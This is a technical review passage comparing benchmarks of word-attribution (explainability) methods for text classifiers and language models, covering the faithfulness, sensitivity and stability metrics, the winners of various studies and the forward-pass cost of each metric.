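Researchers know which words matter when they have planted a cue in the text, but most texts have no planted cue. For those, they usually run several attribution methods on the same classifiers and rank the methods under several criteria. Such a benchmark shows how much the winner depends on the criterion, but not which criterion is right.

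### Five properties in 2020

Atanasova and colleagues published an early comparison that varied the methods, tasks and classifiers together. They tested word omission, LIME, a sampling approximation of Shapley values, and three gradient methods: plain gradients, gradient × input, and guided backpropagation, which passes back only non-negative gradients. Each gradient method had an averaged and a vector-length version, making nine variants in total. The classifiers were BERT, a CNN and an LSTM, and the tasks were e-SNLI, long film reviews and tweet sentiment.

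They scored each variant on five "diagnostic properties":

- **Agreement with human rationales:** how well the top-scored words match the words that annotators marked.
- **Confidence indication:** how accurately a simple regression can predict the classifier's confidence from the gap between a text's scores for the predicted class and its scores for the other classes.
- **Faithfulness:** how much performance the classifier loses as tokens are masked in order of importance.
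- **Rationale consistency:** whether two copies of a classifier with similar internal activations on a text also produce similar attributions for it. Some copies had different training runs and others had random weights.
- **Dataset consistency:** whether two texts that produce similar activations in one classifier also receive similar attributions.

Atanasova and colleagues rescaled each of the five properties to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. In seven of the nine combinations of task and classifier, a gradient method that reduced each token's vector to its length had the best average. LIME did best in the other two, BERT on e-SNLI and the CNN on tweets. The choice of reduction greatly affected some methods' scores. With BERT on e-SNLI, gradient × input scored 0.796 using vector length and 0.364 using the average of the vector's components, while random scores got 0.201. Atanasova and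 colleagues concluded that gradient-based explanations were best for all three classifiers and tasks.

The average is a weak basis for that conclusion, because only one of its five parts is a removal test and another measures plausibility. With BERT on film reviews, random scores averaged 0.517, higher than four of the nine variants, including word omission at 0.323. But gradient methods also did best on the faithfulness property alone, so the conclusion does not depend entirely on the average.

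The best methods were different under confidence indication. Shapley sampling, LIME and word omission predicted the classifier's confidence most accurately. Atanasova and colleagues expected this, since these methods compute their scores from changes in confidence.

### Adding noise instead of removing words

*On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, by Fan Yin and colleagues, compares removal metrics with two criteria that remove nothing. Sensitivity rests on the idea that a classifier should react more strongly to small changes in the words it relies on. The metric adds noise to the embeddings of the top k tokens and looks for the least noise that changes the predicted class:

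Sensitivity(k) = the smallest size of δ for which f(e(x) + δ) ≠ y

Here e(x) is the list of the text's embeddings, y is the predicted class, and δ is noise that can be non-zero only for the top k tokens. The size of δ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Lower scores are better because they mean a small amount of noise on the chosen tokens is enough.

Nobody can compute the exact minimum for a large network, so Yin and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on classifiers. The attack moves the embeddings in small steps that lower the predicted class's score, keeping them within a set distance of where they started. A binary search then finds the shortest distance at which the attack succeeds. Yin and colleagues repeat this for the top 10% to 50% of tokens and report the area under the curve.

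They also introduce attribution methods based on the same attack. The most successful, VaPGD, runs 50 steps of PGD on the whole text and scores each token by how far its embedding moves.

The benchmark used two-class versions of SST-2, Yelp reviews and AG News, with 200 test texts from each. The classifiers were BERT and a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions. Results are averages over three training runs. The removal metrics replaced tokens with a padding symbol. The table gives the results for BERT on SST-2, and for the BiLSTM on AG News it gives two of the four metrics. Higher stability (explained below) is better.

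| Method | BERT, SST-2: comprehensiveness | BERT, SST-2: sufficiency | BERT, SST-2: sensitivity | BERT, SST-2: stability | BiLSTM, AG News: comprehensiveness | BiLSTM, AG News: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | **0.562** | **0.208** | 0.626 | 0.458 | 0.591 | 11.915 |
| Word omission | 0.498 | **0.208** | 0.655 | 0.604 | 0.513 | 12.573 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.286 | 0.711 | 0.729 | **0.657** | 12.608 |
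| PGD × input | 0.390 | 0.284 | 0.560 | 0.605 | 0.430 | 11.302 |
| VaPGD | 0.373 | 0.277 | **0.542** | **0.853** | 0.113 | **9.740** |
| Gradient, vector length | 0.371 | 0.286 | 0.546 | 0.850 | 0.061 | 10.485 |
| DeepLift | 0.266 | 0.367 | 0.820 | 0.351 | 0.381 | 12.146 |
| Gradient × input | 0.257 | 0.371 | 0.814 | 0.336 | 0.345 | 13.286 |
| Random | 0.202 | 0.412 | 0.853 | −0.343 | 0.062 | 13.712 |

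With BERT, LIME had the best comprehensiveness on all three datasets, and either LIME or word omission had the best sufficiency. VaPGD had the best sensitivity on every dataset with both classifiers. The rankings differed most for the BiLSTM on AG News, where the length of the gradient vector did no better than random scores on comprehensiveness (0.061 against 0.062) but came second on sensitivity.

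The best method also changed with the number of tokens. For BERT on Yelp, word omission was best at finding a few influential tokens under both comprehensiveness and sensitivity. With more tokens, integrated gradients overtook it on comprehensiveness and VaPGD on sensitivity.

One reason for the reversals is that sensitivity ignores whether a word supports the prediction. Suppose a review contains "hate" but the classifier rates it positive. Removing "hate" would not lower the positive probability, so comprehensiveness does not reward ranking it highly. Sensitivity does, because noise could make "hate" more negative and flip the prediction. Methods based on vector length suit sensitivity because they also ignore the sign of a word's contribution.

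A short calculation shows how close the match is. Near a given input, treat a two-class classifier as linear, let m be the margin by which the predicted class leads, and let gᵢ be the gradient of that margin for token i. The least noise that closes the margin, when only the tokens in a set S can change, is:

m / √( the sum, over tokens i in S, of |gᵢ|² )

The noise required is smallest when the perturbed tokens are those with the longest gradients. If m is 2 and three tokens have gradient lengths of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, perturbing the first two takes noise of size 4.0, while perturbing the first and third takes about 4.9. Ranking tokens by gradient length therefore optimizes sensitivity for a locally linear classifier, just as ranking them by word omission optimizes single-token flip for two classes.

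VaPGD improves on the gradient by using the same attack as the metric to follow the classifier's curvature, so its win is unsurprising. Its lead over gradient length was also small, and with the BiLSTM the difference was not significant in t-tests for three of the six comparisons on sensitivity and stability.

Yin and colleagues argue that sensitivity avoids the unfamiliar inputs that removal creates, because it keeps the sentence intact and changes its embeddings only slightly. But the altered embeddings do not belong to any word, and an attack searches for directions in which the classifier responds badly. Hase and colleagues' objection to unfamiliar inputs could therefore apply here too.

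They also tested the metrics themselves. In 50 SST-2 texts, they replaced the four top-ranked tokens with random tokens one at a time, starting with the least important of the four, and recorded what share of the total change in score had occurred after each replacement. If the tokens differ in importance, later replacements should change the score more. Sensitivity showed this pattern, while comprehensiveness changed by roughly equal amounts each time. However, the comparison used LIME's tokens for comprehensiveness and VaPGD's for sensitivity, so the difference could come from the attribution methods instead of the metrics.

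Yin and colleagues also ran an experiment on sentence structure, which partially checks attributions against a known answer. In "I saw a cat with a telescope", a parser has to decide whether "with" attaches to "saw" or "cat", and the noun "telescope" determines the answer, so a faithful attribution should rank it highly. On 100 such sentences, LIME had the best comprehensiveness (0.195) and VaPGD the best sensitivity (3.358, compared with 10.928 for random scores; lower is better). VaPGD and gradient length tended to rank the deciding noun highest. This supports the methods that do well on sensitivity, but only weakly, because a parser could sometimes guess correctly from the verb and preposition alone.

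### Similar texts, different reasons

Stability, the other new criterion, is based on the assumption that a faithful method should rank words in a similar order for two texts that the classifier treats as similar. Yin and colleagues replace words with synonyms, starting from the highest-ranked word and choosing the synonym that changes the ranking most. They replace at most four words, and the probability of the predicted class should change by no more than 0.1 for BERT or 0.2 for the BiLSTM. The score is the rank correlation between the attributions for the original and altered texts.

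LIME, which scored best on comprehensiveness, did badly on stability. With BERT, it scored 0.115 on AG News and 0.002 on Yelp, against 0.869 and 0.832 for VaPGD. Some of this may be sampling noise. LIME fitted its linear model to at most 800 altered texts, and Yelp reviews average 120 tokens, so two runs on the same review could produce different rankings.

High stability alone is not evidence of faithfulness. Substituting synonyms leaves every word in its place, so an attribution that ranked words by their order in the text would get a perfect stability score without using the classifier.

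The substitutes are also often poor. In a business story, the search replaced "general motors" with "comprehensive motors" and "billion" with "trillion", and DeepLift's rankings for the two versions had a correlation of 0.317. In two of the BERT examples that Yin and colleagues print, the substitution changes the predicted probability by 0.12 and 0.15, which exceeds their own limit.

Low stability is also ambiguous, because the attribution may have changed when the classifier really did use different words. Ju and colleagues call this problem "logic trap 3". People tend to reason alike about two texts that mean the same thing, but neural networks are sensitive to small changes, which is why attacks on them succeed. Requiring the same predicted class is a weak safeguard, because in a two-class task even a model that reasoned at random would keep its prediction half the time.

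Ju and colleagues could not test this with attribution methods, because the reliability of those methods was in question, so they built a two-part model. One network selects about 20% of the words in an SST-2 sentence, and another classifies the sentence from those words alone. A different selection therefore means the model used different evidence. The model was 85.6% accurate. They then used TextFooler, which attacks classifiers by swapping words for synonyms, to search for a version of each sentence that kept the prediction but changed the selection as much as possible.

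With 10% of the words changed, 31.8% of SST-2 sentences had a version whose selected words did not overlap at all with the original selection. With 20% changed, 50.5% did. Ju and colleagues counted a synonym as the same word, so the substitutions themselves did not cause the mismatch. A faithful attribution would have to change completely for these pairs, and a stability test would penalize that change.

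The experiment shows that such pairs exist, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary classifier changes which words it relies on. A model that may use only a few words might switch from "great" to "superb" when either is enough, whereas BERT can use both at once. Yin and colleagues also limit how much the probability can change, which is stricter than requiring the same predicted class. But both procedures search for the worst case, so the objection applies directly to stability. Yin and colleagues concede that a low score could come from either the model or the attribution method.

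Atanasova and colleagues had already noted that similar predictions can come from different reasoning, so the dataset consistency metric in their 2020 benchmark tests whether texts that produce similar activations inside the classifier also get similar attributions. The correlations were only low to moderate. The metric also only partly solves the problem, because it averages activations across layers and units, and two texts could have similar averages for different reasons.

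Ju and colleagues suggest making the classifier more robust or excluding low-confidence predictions. Retraining for robustness produces a different classifier, which is also the drawback of training it to handle missing words.

### What researchers did in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly went back to removing words or parts of words. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package for benchmarking eight attribution methods, all developed by others, on text classifiers. The package measures faithfulness with four metrics: soft sufficiency, soft comprehensiveness, and two that track performance as the top tokens are masked or dropped. It also measures plausibility and simplicity, which is how far an attribution concentrates on a few words.

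Dhaini and colleagues ran it on film reviews with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. DeepLift had the highest overall faithfulness, particularly on the soft metrics. SHAP was best on plausibility and integrated gradients on simplicity. They chose the soft metrics because they consider them more accurate than the hard ones. That choice may partly explain DeepLift's result, since in Zhao and Aletras's tests DeepLift also did well under soft comprehensiveness but poorly under the hard version.

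Papers that introduce a new method usually include a benchmark. Han, Lee and Lee (2025) introduce Contrast-CAT, which compares the classifier's internal activations on a text with its activations on texts it assigns to other classes, and gives high scores to tokens where the two differ. They measured AOPC and log-odds, a logarithmic measure of the change in probability, after removing 10% to 90% of the tokens, starting once with the most important and once with the least important. With BERT on four datasets, Contrast-CAT came first in all 16 comparisons. On SST-2, its AOPC was 0.654 when the most important tokens were removed first, compared with 0.463 for the runner-up.

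Two features of the design make this win less informative. Contrast-CAT computes 30 attributions for each text, deletes each attribution's top tokens one by one, and keeps only the attributions whose deletions lower the predicted probability most. It therefore selects for nearly the same quantity that AOPC measures. This is a milder form of Zhou and Shah's search for the best possible score, which would have been a natural method to compare against. The 11 methods in the main comparison also did not include LIME, word omission, SHAP or integrated gradients, which had won under removal in earlier studies.

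Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on language models that generate text, so their results do not apply directly to classifiers. Under the soft metrics, HETA came first by wide margins on all three datasets with each of the three models in the main comparison. On one dataset with GPT-J, its soft comprehensiveness was 10.3 and the next best method's was 2.05. One of HETA's three components measures how the model's output changes when a token is masked, which resembles what the metric measures. The soft metrics they used also do not control how much of the text each method keeps, the problem that Huang and Chan identified in this setting.

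They also added their own metric, Dependent Sentence Attribution, and built a dataset for it. Each text joins an irrelevant story to a passage containing the answer to a question. The score is the share of the attribution on important tokens in the passage minus the share on important tokens in the story. HETA again scored highest, with results from 4.25 to 5.10. But the metric's definition makes the attributions for each text sum to 1, and HETA never gives a token a negative attribution, so its result could not exceed 1. The published numbers must be on some other scale.

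*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) traces a prediction back through a frozen language model in one backward pass. It measures "disruption", the probability left after zeroing the top tokens' embeddings, and "recovery", the probability left when only the top tokens keep their embeddings. Its total score is recovery minus disruption. Disruption and recovery correspond closely to comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

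The new method had the best total on all three datasets with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On IMDb, the only sentiment dataset, it scored 30.17. Attention from the last layer came second with 11.89, while random scores got 1.49 and plain gradients 0.06. On disruption alone, where lower is better, attention-based scores beat the new method on the other two datasets, with 5.26 against 5.79 on one and 17.06 against 17.73 on the other. The comparison again left out LIME, SHAP and word omission.

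Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that zeroed embeddings may create inputs unlike those the model was trained on. To check for this, they compared their method's scores for 1,024 attention heads with the effects of replacing each head's activations. The correlation of 0.80 supports the method's scores for attention heads, but the comparison did not test its ranking of input tokens.

In *Behind the [MASK]*, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026) used removal metrics to compare classifiers instead of attribution methods. They trained three BERT classifiers to detect dementia from transcripts of speech, explained them with integrated gradients, and masked or restored the top-ranked tokens. The most accurate classifier (83%), which predicts a diagnosis by filling in a masked word at the end of a prompt, had the least faithful attributions. Restoring the half of the tokens that integrated gradients ranked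 as the strongest evidence of dementia lowered that classifier's dementia score by 0.092 but raised the other two classifiers' scores by about 0.122.

Such scores are an unreliable way to compare classifiers without the normalisation that Edin and colleagues recommend. The negative result is still a warning sign, although Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde note that masking half a transcript may create an unfamiliar input. They also ran SHAP on the most accurate classifier, and it agreed with integrated gradients on whether a word pointed towards or away from dementia for only 11 of 20 highlighted words. They did not run the removal tests on SHAP's attributions, so the study cannot show which method was more faithful.

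All three papers that introduced a method in 2025 and 2026 reported that it came first on their main measure. The new methods may well be better, but the same results would appear if researchers tended to choose metrics that resemble their methods, left out strong competitors, or did not publish methods that lost. A benchmark that introduces no method, such as EvalxNLP, has none to favor when choosing metrics or to leave unpublished if it loses, but which method wins still depends on the metrics included.

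### Which method came first

The table lists the winners. The last four rows give results from the tests of removal rules, soft metrics, searches and planted cues.

| Study | Criterion | How the test changes the text | Method that came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasova and colleagues | Average of five properties | Masks tokens, for one of the five | Gradient methods by vector length in seven of nine cases, LIME in two |
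| Yin and colleagues | Comprehensiveness, BERT | Pads tokens | LIME |
| Yin and colleagues | Comprehensiveness, BiLSTM | Pads tokens | Integrated gradients on two datasets, LIME on one |
| Yin and colleagues | Sensitivity | Adds noise to embeddings | VaPGD (their own) |
| Yin and colleagues | Stability | Substitutes synonyms | VaPGD (their own), tied with integrated gradients in one of six cases |
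| Dhaini and colleagues | Faithfulness, mainly soft metrics | Blanks parts of embeddings | DeepLift |
| Dhaini and colleagues | Plausibility | Makes no change | SHAP |
| Han and colleagues | AOPC and log-odds | Removes tokens in both orders | Contrast-CAT (their own) |
| Pramanik and colleagues | Soft metrics, text generation | Blanks parts of embeddings | HETA (their own) |
| Jantsch and colleagues | Recovery minus disruption | Zeroes embeddings | Layer-wise target propagation (their own) |
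| Ju and colleagues | Drop or area under three removal rules | Deletes, replaces or pads words | Word omission, input marginalisation and HEDGE respectively |
| Zhao and Aletras | Beating random scores under soft comprehensiveness | Blanks parts of embeddings | DeepLift |
| Zhou and Shah | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency | Deletes words | Beam search, ahead of LIME |
| Bastings and colleagues | Finding a planted cue, BERT | Makes no change at test time | Gradient, vector length |

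## What each metric costs to compute

Scoring one attribution can take a single run of the classifier or many thousands, depending on the metric. Chan and colleagues therefore compared metrics on how much computation they need as well as on diagnosticity. They argue that a fast metric lets researchers learn sooner whether a change to an attribution method helped, and that it could also be used to detect unfaithful attributions in a deployed system as they arise.

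Cost was counted in forward passes because running the model accounts for most of the computation. The count also does not depend on the hardware, so researchers with different machines can compare figures.

### Forward passes for the six common metrics

The table gives the average number of passes that Chan and colleagues measured for scoring one attribution of one text.

| Metric | SST | IMDB | AG News | Average |
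|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token flip | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Sufficiency | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Flip fraction | 9.3 | 78.7 | 30.0 | 39.4 |
| Correlation | 20.3 | 193.1 | 47.7 | 87.1 |
| Monotonicity | 20.3 | 193.1 | 47.7 | 87.1 |

These counts of classifier passes follow from the formulas and leave out the pass on the full text, which the classifier makes anyway to produce its prediction. Single-token flip deletes one token and needs one pass. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each need five passes, one for each percentage, however long the text is. Correlation deletes each token in turn and monotonicity deletes them cumulatively, so both need one pass per token, and their rows give the average text length in tokens.

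Flip fraction stops as soon as the predicted class changes, so it takes between one pass and as many passes as the text has tokens. A good ranking takes fewer passes to score than a bad one. On average, the metric went through 41% of the tokens on IMDB, 46% on SST and 63% on AG News.

Chan and colleagues counted the passes for one attribution at a time, which overstates how many a comparison of several methods needs. Correlation deletes each token separately, so the resulting texts are the same for every attribution. A comparison of eight methods needs those passes only once per text, or about 11 per method instead of 87. Monotonicity needs new passes for each attribution, but their outputs can also be used to compute flip fraction, single-token flip and a comprehensiveness score with a removal level for every token.

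### Diagnosticity first, then cost

Chan and colleagues put diagnosticity ahead of speed when choosing a metric, because a fast metric is useless if it cannot assess faithfulness. Researchers short of time or hardware may choose a faster metric if its diagnosticity is still acceptable. Chan and colleagues give no minimum for acceptable diagnosticity, but they consider single-token flip's, at under 10%, too low.

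By this rule, they recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Both are more diagnostic than flip fraction and need fewer passes. Both are also about as diagnostic as monotonicity, with a small fraction of the passes.

Comprehensiveness has the highest average diagnosticity, but the case for sufficiency depends on how little computation it needs, which matters less for short texts. With BERT on SST, monotonicity was clearly more diagnostic than sufficiency and needed only 20 passes. Someone weighing diagnosticity against computation to explain BERT's predictions for single sentences could therefore choose monotonicity over sufficiency.

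The two recommended metrics take little compute because they test only five removal levels. Edin and colleagues remove one token at a time, so their versions need N passes for a text of N tokens, the same as monotonicity. On an average IMDB review, the five levels remove about 2, 10, 19, 39 and 97 tokens, so the metrics skip every removal between 39 and 97. Chan and colleagues did not test whether more levels would raise diagnosticity. The gain may be small on long texts. Edin and colleagues suspect that classifiers rely on a small part of a long text, and if so, most removals change nothing and only dilute the average.

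### Searches, samples and retraining

Normalised AOPC takes much more computation because it needs the highest and lowest possible scores for each text. Edin and colleagues estimate that finding both by beam search takes about B × N² passes, where B is the beam size and N is the number of tokens. With a beam size of 5 and 100 tokens, that is 50,000 passes, or 10,000 times as many as five-level comprehensiveness needs. This took about one minute for BERT on an A100 GPU, and about ten minutes for texts of 512 tokens, the most BERT accepts.

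On AG News, where the search needed a beam size of 1,000, the formula gives about 1.4 million passes for a text of median length (37 words). That is slightly more than for a 512-token text with a beam size of 5. The formula gives an upper estimate, since rankings that have removed the same words in a different order can share a pass.

Storing the classifier's outputs also reduces the number of passes needed for the exact version, which tries every order of removal. Edin and colleagues count N! passes, or about 479 million for 12 tokens. But the output depends only on which tokens are missing, and 12 tokens have 4,096 subsets, so 4,096 passes are enough.

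The limits depend on the classifier and the text but not on the attribution, so researchers can compute them once for each text and reuse them for every attribution method. A live system doesn't benefit from this because each new text needs its own search.

Pass counts only roughly predict running time. A 512-token text needs 26 times as many passes as a 100-token text but took only about ten times as long. Zhou and Shah timed their beam-search attribution on SST sentences using an RTX 3080, a consumer GPU. Each sentence took 0.38 seconds with a beam size of 1 and 4.37 seconds with a beam size of 100, compared with 4.75 seconds for LIME. The wider beam needs roughly 80 times as many passes but took under 12 times as long, probably because a GPU can process many texts at once and a narrow beam leaves much of that capacity unused.

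The π-Soft metrics, which equalise how much of the text each attribution keeps, need the same number of passes whatever the text length. Huang and Chan test 19 retention levels and average over 15 random draws at each, so each metric takes 285 passes per attribution, and the two together take 570. Each metric needs 57 times as many passes as five-level comprehensiveness, but fewer than monotonicity for texts longer than 285 tokens.

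Tests that retrain the classifier add training runs. With steps of 10%, the recursive test needs nine classifiers for each attribution method, plus one trained on the full texts and one on fully masked texts, which all methods can share. Eight methods and a random baseline take 83 training runs in total. The test also needs attributions for the whole training set, because those texts are masked too. For IMDB, with 25,000 training reviews, nine rounds of LIME at 1,000 altered texts per review would take 225 million passes. Training one classifier to handle masked words avoids nearly all of this, since it takes about twice the usual training and no retraining afterwards.

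The extra computation that retraining requires may not change the conclusion. Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA came first and its closest competitor second on two retraining tests, as on their other metrics. They don't give the retraining scores, so readers can't tell how close the results were.

### A worked total

Suppose a researcher wants to compare eight attribution methods on 1,000 texts of 100 tokens each, using comprehensiveness and sufficiency at five levels and monotonicity. The classifier is BERT, and the researcher has stored its prediction for each full text. There are 8,000 attributions to score:

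8,000 × (5 + 5 + 100) = 880,000 forward passes

Monotonicity accounts for 91% of the total. Its passes already include the five that comprehensiveness needs, so reusing them would reduce the total to 840,000.

Edin and colleagues' one-minute figure implies a speed of about 50,000 passes a minute. At that speed, the whole evaluation would take about 18 minutes on one A100. The table shows how long other choices would take for the same 8,000 attributions at the same speed.

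| Metric | Forward passes | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token flip | 8,000 | 10 seconds |
| Comprehensiveness or sufficiency, five levels | 40,000 | 50 seconds |
| Correlation, passes shared between methods | 100,000 | 2 minutes |
| Monotonicity | 800,000 | 16 minutes |
| One π-Soft metric | 2,280,000 | 46 minutes |
| Normalised comprehensiveness, beam size 5 | 50,800,000 | 17 hours |

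Computing the attributions also takes time. Suppose the eight methods are attention, gradient saliency, gradient × input, DeepLift, integrated gradients with 50 steps, word omission, and LIME and KernelSHAP with 1,000 altered texts each. For one text they need about 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 50 + 100 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,155 forward passes, or 2.2 million for all the texts, not counting the backward passes that gradients require. LIME and KernelSHAP account for 93% of that. Scoring all the attributions with five-level comprehensiveness and sufficiency takes 80,000 passes, less than 4% of the number needed to compute them.

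### When the model is a large language model

Each pass takes far more computation on a large language model, and researchers have responded by testing fewer texts. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, studied how removing attention layers from five language models affects the faithfulness of LIME and KernelSHAP. They chose comprehensiveness and sufficiency partly because Chan and colleagues had found them efficient, but still scored only 200 texts from each of eight datasets for computational reasons.

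Scoring the attributions probably took less of their computation than producing them. They used five removal levels, so the two metrics together take ten passes per attribution. If each attribution used 1,000 altered texts, producing it would take 100 times as many passes.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* that explaining 50 texts with LIME, using 1,000 altered versions of each, takes 50,000 queries and costs over $100 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. At that rate, scoring the 50 attributions with both five-level metrics would take 500 queries and cost about a dollar. The π-Soft metrics could not run on GPT-4o because they alter the model's embeddings, which OpenAI does not let users access.

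Liu and colleagues cut the cost by computing attributions on a cheaper model. They first check on a sample that these attributions are good enough for the expensive model, then use them only for texts on which the two models agree. Fidelity here means how well the simple model fitted by LIME or KernelSHAP predicts the expensive model's outputs. They report over 90% of the original fidelity at about 11% of the cost. The fidelity is this high partly because the check is designed to reject cheaper models that fall below 90%.

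Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, counted the tokens that models process, which is also how providers charge. They asked models including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and ChatGPT-5 to decide whether two database records describe the same thing. Asking a model to score the words itself takes a single query, but on a removal test where lower is better, these scores got 0.13 to 0.31, while methods that alter the input and query the model repeatedly got below 0.1. Some of that gap may be circular, because the better methods also remove or replace parts of the input.

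A hybrid method that altered only the parts the model had named came close to the repeated-query methods. It used one to two orders of magnitude fewer tokens according to the body of the paper, but up to one order fewer according to the published abstract.

For language models' written explanations, low compute and high diagnosticity do not seem to conflict either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts one model call for the metrics that cut the reasoning short or replace it with filler, and two for those that add mistakes or paraphrase. The filler metric was also usually the most diagnostic in Zaman and Srivastava's tests. A metric that makes the model unlearn each reasoning step separately needs far more compute, much as retraining does for token attributions.

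Computing time should therefore matter little when choosing between simple removal metrics if the attributions come from LIME or KernelSHAP, but it matters more when the attributions are quick to compute. On Llama with 8 billion parameters, Huang and Chan needed 0.31 seconds to compute attention scores for an IMDB review and 0.63 seconds for gradient saliency. One forward pass takes no longer than computing the attention scores, so 285 passes run one after another would take up to 88 seconds. Batching them would reduce this. Huang and Chan also applied their metrics to a 70-billion-parameter Llama on a single GPU by storing its weights at lower precision.

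The computation needed for normalisation is harder to avoid. Tropeano and colleagues compared raw scores between versions of a model with different numbers of layers, although Edin and colleagues had shown that such comparisons are unreliable without normalisation. Normalising would take one search for each of 1,600 texts on each of 85 versions (five models with 0 to 16 layers removed), or 136,000 searches. At 50,000 passes per search, that is 6.8 billion passes on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Here a researcher would do better to normalise a small sample of texts than to report raw scores for all of them, because using more texts reduces random error but cannot correct a difference in scale between two models.

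Reliability is a bigger obstacle than computing time to checking single attributions in live use. Five extra passes per prediction may be practical, but with BERT even comprehensiveness failed to rank a real attribution above random numbers on about one text in four. Zhou and Shah also doubt that speed matters much in practice, because people mostly use explanations for debugging and auditing, where they can wait a few seconds for a better one.
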